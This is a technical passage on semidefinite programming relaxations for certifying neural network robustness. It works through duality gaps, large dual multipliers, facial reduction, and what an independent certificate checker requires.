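Removing directions from an SDP also changes its dual, which provides the certificates. In exact arithmetic, network relaxations have no duality gap, but the multipliers for the original constraints may have to be very large. If there were a gap, the reduced problem might prove a margin that no multipliers for the original constraints could prove, and a checker would have to verify the reduction as well as the final multipliers.

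### A gap, and a bound that closes it

A close relative of the three-by-three example in the opening section shows what can go wrong in general:

$$\min_{x_1,x_2}\ x_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad X=\begin{pmatrix}0&x_1&0\\x_1&x_2&0\\0&0&x_1+1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The zero in the corner forces $x_1=0$, so the optimal value is 0. A dual matrix $S\succeq0$ proves a lower bound on $x_1$ through the inequality

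$$0\;\le\;\mathrm{tr}(SX)=(2S_{12}+S_{33})\,x_1+S_{22}\,x_2+S_{33}.$$

A bound on $x_1$ alone requires the coefficient of $x_1$ to be 1 and that of $x_2$ to be 0. But $S_{22}=0$ forces $S_{12}=0$, so $S_{33}=1$ and the inequality gives only $x_1\ge-1$, which leaves a duality gap of 1.

A more direct attempt at a proof fails because $x_2$ has no upper limit. For any $\delta>0$, taking $v=(\tfrac1{2\sqrt\delta},\sqrt\delta,0)$ gives $v^\top Xv=x_1+\delta x_2\ge0$, so $x_1\ge-\delta x_2$. However small $\delta$ is, $-\delta x_2$ can be arbitrarily negative, so no single $\delta$ gives a lower bound on $x_1$.

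Adding the constraint $x_2\le K$ for some $K>0$ closes the gap, even though every feasible $X$ is still singular and the primal therefore has no interior. With the constraint, $x_1\ge-\delta K$ for every $\delta$, so the dual value rises to 0.

No multipliers attain this value, because that would require $S_{12}=\tfrac12$ and $S_{22}=0$ together. To prove $x_1\ge-\eta$ for a small $\eta>0$, we need

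$$S_{11}\;\ge\;\frac{K(1-\eta)^2}{4\eta},$$

which is about 250,000 for $K=1$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$. Multipliers always grow without limit when they approach a dual value that none attains. If they stayed bounded, some of them would converge to a feasible point with exactly that value.

### Networks have no exact gap

The cap works because of a standard duality result from the opening section, which says that the primal and dual optimal values agree if the dual is strictly feasible and its value is finite. With the cap, $S=I$ and a multiplier of 1 on $x_2\le K$ give a strictly feasible dual point. Without the cap, the dual constraints force $S_{22}=0$, so no dual point is strictly feasible.

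The same result applies to network relaxations. What follows is a derivation from the duality theorem, not a result taken from the verification literature. It needs two facts:

- The feasible set is not empty, because any real run of the network gives a feasible $P$.
- The feasible set is bounded, as the trace bound of Ueda and colleagues shows even without intervals on hidden layers.

Write the constraints as $\mathrm{tr}(A_kP)=b_k$ and $\mathrm{tr}(B_jP)\ge h_j$. Suppose that no dual point has a positive definite $S$ and positive multipliers on all the inequalities. The separation argument behind facial reduction then gives a nonzero $D\succeq0$ with

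$$\mathrm{tr}(A_kD)=0,\qquad \mathrm{tr}(B_jD)\ge0,\qquad \mathrm{tr}(CD)\le0 .$$

If $P$ is feasible, so is $P+\tau D$ for every $\tau\ge0$, and its trace grows without bound as $\tau$ increases. This contradicts the boundedness of the feasible set, so the dual is strictly feasible. The dual value is finite because the objective value at any feasible $P$ bounds it from above. Hence $p^\star=d^\star$.

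We can also construct a strictly feasible dual point explicitly. For a neuron with input $s$ and output $z$,

$$z(z-s)=\tfrac12z^2-\tfrac12s^2+\tfrac12(z-s)^2 .$$

Each ReLU equation thus contributes a positive square for the neuron itself and a negative square that involves only the previous layer. Giving earlier layers much larger multipliers outweighs the negative squares, and the input intervals absorb those from the first layer. A sufficiently low claimed bound then takes care of the linear terms. For $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $-1\le x\le1$ and margin $-z$, multipliers of 1 on the interval and the ReLU equation, 0.1 on both ReLU inequalities and a claimed bound of $-10$ leave

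$$9+0.1x-1.2z+x^2-xz+z^2,$$

whose matrix $S$ is positive definite. A bound of $-10$ is useless as a certificate, but it shows that the dual has an interior.

The argument holds for networks of any depth, with or without hidden intervals, and within any nonempty piece that a branching verifier creates. If the SDP for a piece has no feasible matrix, the dual value is infinite, so some dual multipliers prove that the piece is empty.

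Ueda and colleagues allow for a duality gap because they start from a version of the strong duality theorem that requires both the primal and the dual to be strictly feasible. Their theorem is correct, but strict feasibility of one problem is enough, and their own trace bound establishes it for the dual. The exact primal and dual optimal values are therefore equal even for the 16-layer networks, where the solver SDPA solved none of the original programs, so those failures came from the computation and not from a duality gap.

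### Large multipliers

The dual may still fail to attain its optimum. Take the inactive neuron from the discussion of deep networks, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[-2,-1]$, and include the interval $[0,0]$ on $z$. If the margin is $0.001-z$, its true minimum is 0.001. For any $\kappa>0$,

$$0.001-z=\Big(0.001-\frac1{4\kappa}\Big)+\kappa\Big(z-\frac1{2\kappa}\Big)^2-\kappa z^2 .$$

The interval gives $z^2\le0$, so the last term cannot be negative. With $\kappa=500$ this proves a margin of 0.0005, and larger values of $\kappa$ prove margins as close to 0.001 as we like.

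No multipliers prove 0.001 exactly. They would have to leave a quadratic expression in $x$ and $z$ that is never negative. At $z=0$ and $x=-1.5$, the interval on $x$ and the inequality $z\ge x$ both contribute negative amounts, so their multipliers must be zero. Then no $x^2$ term is left to balance the product $xz$ in the ReLU equation, so that equation's multiplier must be zero too. The remaining expression is $\kappa z^2$ minus a positive multiple of $z$, which is negative for small positive $z$.

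Certification only requires a positive bound, so the gap between $p^\star$ and zero matters more than attainment. If the margin were 0.1 instead of 0.001, this identity would require only $\kappa>2.5$. The triangle cut supplies the plain inequality $z\le0$, which removes the problem in this example because a multiplier of 1 is then enough to prove the full margin.

Dual attainment is also why Zhang and colleagues need a condition such as Slater's before they can treat a failed search for multipliers as evidence that a low-rank solution isn't optimal. If the dual doesn't attain its value, no multipliers give an $S\succeq0$ with $SY=0$, even when $YY^\top$ is optimal.

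### Strong duality for layered convex relaxations and DeepSDP

In 2019, Salman and colleagues proved strong duality without Slater's condition for relaxations that enclose each activation separately. They allowed a small violation of every constraint and tracked, layer by layer, how far the reachable values could move. They showed that the optimal value falls by at most a constant $C$ times the size of the violation.

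The graph of the optimal value against the violation therefore stays above a cone with its tip at $p^\star$. A hyperplane that separates the cone from the attainable values cannot be vertical, so its slopes give multipliers that attain the dual optimum, and their norm is at most $C$.

The capped three-by-three example shows why this argument doesn't carry over to SDPs. If the zero in its corner becomes $\epsilon$, $x_1$ can fall to $-\sqrt{\epsilon K}$. A square root is infinitely steep at zero, so no constant $C$ works and the multipliers are unbounded.

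Salman and colleagues give two small networks for which Slater's condition fails. In one, the weight is 0 and the bias is $-1$, so the neuron's input is always $-1$. If that input is given the loose bounds $[-1,1]$, the upper and lower bounds on the ReLU meet at $-1$, so no point lies strictly between them. In the other, the input $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the first neuron computes $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and a second neuron has input $z-1$. Requiring the second neuron to be active forces $x=z=1$. Salman and colleagues note that branching can produce cases like this.

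The SDP for the second network has no interior either, but modest multipliers still prove the exact lower bound on $x$:

$$x=1+(1-x^2)+3(z-1)-3z(z-x)+(x-1.5z+0.5)^2+0.75(z-1)^2 .$$

So a missing interior does not always lead to large multipliers.

The published proof of the perturbation lemma is flawed because it measures the distance from a perturbed value to the nearest unperturbed one without accounting for intervals that may exclude that nearest point. Suppose the input is in $[-1,1]$, two neurons compute $x^2$ and $x$, and a later interval requires the first to be at most zero. The relaxation then allows only $x=0$. If the lower bound on $x^2$ may be violated by $\epsilon$, the second neuron can reach $-\sqrt\epsilon$, which contradicts the lemma.

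The primal and dual optimal values still agree in this case, since $x+\kappa x^2\ge-\frac1{4\kappa}$ for every $\kappa>0$, but no multipliers attain the dual optimum. This problem does not arise for ReLU networks because their triangle relaxation is a linear program, and linear programming duality guarantees that the optimal values are equal and attained.

For DeepSDP, the 2025 lemma of Azuma and colleagues requires attained optima and a bounded set of optimal multipliers. Their theorem for inputs in a Euclidean ball requires the whole feasible set of DeepSDP to be bounded. No DeepSDP with a feasible point can satisfy this stronger condition as stated, because lowering the claimed bound by any amount gives another feasible point.

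By the boundedness argument above, the optimal values are equal even if neither condition holds. The argument requires the lifted SDP's feasible set to be bounded, which the input set and ReLU constraints guarantee. Whether DeepSDP attains its optimum is a separate question.

### From the reduced dual to the original one

Facial reduction starts from an exposing matrix. Write it as

$$W=-\sum_k w_kA_k\succeq0,\qquad \sum_k b_kw_k=0,$$

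where the minus sign is only for convenience, and let the columns of $V$ form a basis of its kernel. (Inequalities can contribute to $W$ too, with nonnegative multipliers.) Since $WP=0$ for every feasible $P$, the substitution $P=VRV^\top$ matches the feasible matrices of the two problems one to one and keeps their objective values, so the optimal value stays the same.

Now take a feasible point $y$ of the reduced dual. With $S=C-\sum_k y_kA_k$, this means that $V^\top SV\succeq0$, although $S$ itself may have negative eigenvalues. For every feasible $P$,

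$$\mathrm{tr}(CP)-\sum_k b_ky_k=\mathrm{tr}(SVRV^\top)=\mathrm{tr}\big((V^\top SV)R\big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

This holds in particular for the lifted matrix of any real run, so the reduced dual point bounds the true margin of the original network once we add the constant $c_0$. A checker needs only $y$ and the numbers $w_k$ from the reduction.

Sometimes we can also turn $y$ into a feasible point of the original dual. Replacing every $y_k$ by $y_k+\kappa w_k$ changes $S$ to $S+\kappa W$ and leaves the bound unchanged, since $\sum_k b_kw_k=0$. Let the columns of $U$ span the range of $W$. In the basis formed by $V$ and $U$,

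$$S+\kappa W=\begin{pmatrix}S_{VV}&S_{VU}\\S_{UV}&S_{UU}+\kappa W_{UU}\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{UU}\succ0 .$$

A large enough $\kappa$ makes this matrix positive semidefinite exactly when $S_{VV}\succeq0$ and every vector in the kernel of $S_{VV}$ is also in the kernel of $S_{UV}$. The second condition always holds when $S_{VV}$ is positive definite.

The uncapped three-by-three example fails this test. Reduction proves $x_1=0$, but the dual matrix for this bound has $S_{12}=\tfrac12$ and $S_{22}=0$. Adding $\kappa$ to the corner gives

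$$\begin{pmatrix}\kappa&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $-\tfrac14$ for every $\kappa$. The cap on $x_2$ allows $S_{22}=\delta$ at the cost of lowering the bound by $\delta K$, and then $\kappa=1/(4\delta)$ is enough. This is the same large multiplier as before, so it is the exposing matrix whose weight grows.

We can always meet the condition for networks, because the original dual has a strictly feasible point, which is also strictly feasible for the reduced dual. Mixing a small amount of this point into $y$ makes $S_{VV}$ positive definite and lowers the bound by as little as we like. If the reduction took several rounds, we undo them one at a time, starting with the last.

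Each round undone can increase the multipliers sharply. Consider two variables $x$ and $q$ with the lifted constraints $P[q^2]\le0$ and $P[x^2]\le P[q]$, which force both to be zero in two rounds. With multipliers $\kappa_2$ and $\kappa_1$ on these constraints, the dual proves

$$-x\;\ge\;-\frac1{4\kappa_1}-\frac{\kappa_1^2}{4\kappa_2}.$$

To prove $-x\ge-\eta$, $\kappa_2$ must be at least $\tfrac{27}{256}\eta^{-3}$. For $\eta=10^{-6}$ that is about $10^{17}$, so large that adding 1 to it in double precision changes nothing. The fixed inputs and inactive neurons of the previous section need only one round, so this example illustrates a risk of reductions in general and is not an estimate for typical networks.

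A positive SDP value therefore always has an ordinary certificate. Since $d^\star=p^\star>0$, some feasible $y$ proves a positive margin even if none attains $d^\star$. Exact facial reduction can make a certificate much easier to compute, by avoiding huge multipliers and ensuring that the reduced problem has strictly feasible points, but it does not enlarge the set of inputs that the SDP can certify in principle.

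Substituting an always-active neuron is different because it can tighten the SDP. In the previous section, the margin $x+0.1-z$ had an SDP minimum of $-0.025$, which rose to 0.1 after substituting $z=x$. No multipliers for the original SDP can prove the higher value. A certificate must include the new equation $P[(z-x)^2]=0$ and a proof that the neuron is active. With a multiplier of 5 on that equation,

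$$x+0.1-z=0.05+5\,(z-x-0.1)^2-5\,(z-x)^2,$$

which proves a margin of 0.05.

The multipliers of a stable neuron are easier to recover in the layered linear relaxation. Salman and colleagues show that the multiplier for the neuron's input is the neuron's slope times the multiplier for its output. The two multipliers are therefore equal when the ReLU is always active, and the input's multiplier is zero when the ReLU is always inactive.

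### A face that is only a guess

All of this depends on $W$ being an exact exposing matrix. For example, the margin might be $0.5-1000z$, where the neuron $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has input $x$ in $[-1,\,0.001]$. The neuron's output never exceeds 0.001, so its diagonal entry in $P$ is at most $10^{-6}$, about the size of ordinary solver errors. A numerical routine could easily treat the entry as zero and delete the neuron.

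The reduced problem then gives a margin of 0.5. The true minimum is $-0.5$, at $x=0.001$, so the certificate is false. Solving the reduced problem more accurately doesn't help, because the error is in the problem itself. A single run of the network at $x=0.001$ reveals the mistake, because it gives $z=0.001$, so no valid exposing matrix can remove $z$.

Lifting the multipliers back to the original constraints also catches the error. The original program has no constraint $z^2\le0$, only the interval constraint $z^2\le0.001z$. With multiplier $\kappa$ on it, the best bound on the margin is

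$$0.5-\frac{(1000+0.001\kappa)^2}{4\kappa}.$$

This is largest at $\kappa=10^6$, where it equals $-0.5$. No choice of $\kappa$ gives a false certificate.

More generally, suppose that a computed $W$ satisfies $\mathrm{tr}(WP)\le\tau$ for every feasible $P$, with a small $\tau>0$ in place of zero. Using $\kappa W$ in the dual then lowers the bound by $\kappa\tau$. If the required $\kappa$ is large, a tiny error in the face can use up the whole margin. Deleting the direction leaves this reduction out of the computed bound.

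A verifier can still remove a nearly inactive neuron if it accounts for the neuron's largest effect. In the example, it would replace $1000z$ in the margin with its upper limit of 1 and report $-0.5$. If the neuron feeds a later layer, the verifier must widen that layer's inputs by the corresponding amount. This is a form of loosening, because the new program allows every value the neuron can take.

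### What each change does to the bound

| Change to the program | Matrices that remain feasible | Sound? | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening, as in B-Remove or ε-SDP | All the old ones and possibly more | Yes | Same or lower |
| Facial reduction with an exact $W$ | Exactly the old ones | Yes | Same |
| Substitution of a proven identity | Possibly fewer, but every real run | Yes | Same or higher |
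| Deletion of directions that look empty | Possibly not every real run | No | Can rise above the true margin |

The table covers substitutions that keep all other constraints exact. But in a program split by layers, a substitution replaces some exact products with linear bounds, so it can also lower the value.

A verifier may still use unsound deletion to search for multipliers. It can solve the truncated problem, lift the multipliers to the original constraints, increase the weight on the approximate exposing matrix, and apply the eigenvalue bound. If the bound is positive, the input is robust, however crude the truncation was. If the bound is negative, the test is inconclusive and only computing time is lost.

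To confirm a certificate without trusting the solver, an independent checker needs:

- the exact weights and biases, the clean input, the norm and radius, and the correct class;
- the intervals for all neurons, with enough information to recompute them using outward rounding;
- a proof of every added cut and every substituted identity, such as a nonnegative lower end for the input interval of an always-active neuron;
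- for a certificate in reduced form, the numbers $w_k$ for each round, together with exact proofs that $\sum_k b_kw_k=0$ and that $W$ has no negative eigenvalue on the current face;
- the multipliers for each rival class, and a trace cap if the bound uses the eigenvalue correction.

The checker should build the constraint matrices itself from the weights, because several of the published formulas discussed earlier contain errors, and a checker that accepted the verifier's matrices would accept those errors. The checker must also bound the rounding error in its own eigenvalue computation. For a certificate lifted to the original constraints, it can skip the item on the numbers $w_k$, because the check no longer depends on the reduction.

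The checker uses the dual multipliers and does not need the matrix $P$, the primal value or the solver's report of success. For the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2018, $P$ has 644,680 distinct entries, while the dual of the original relaxation has 2,135 multipliers per rival class. For all nine rival classes, that is 19,215 numbers, or about 150 kilobytes per image in double precision.
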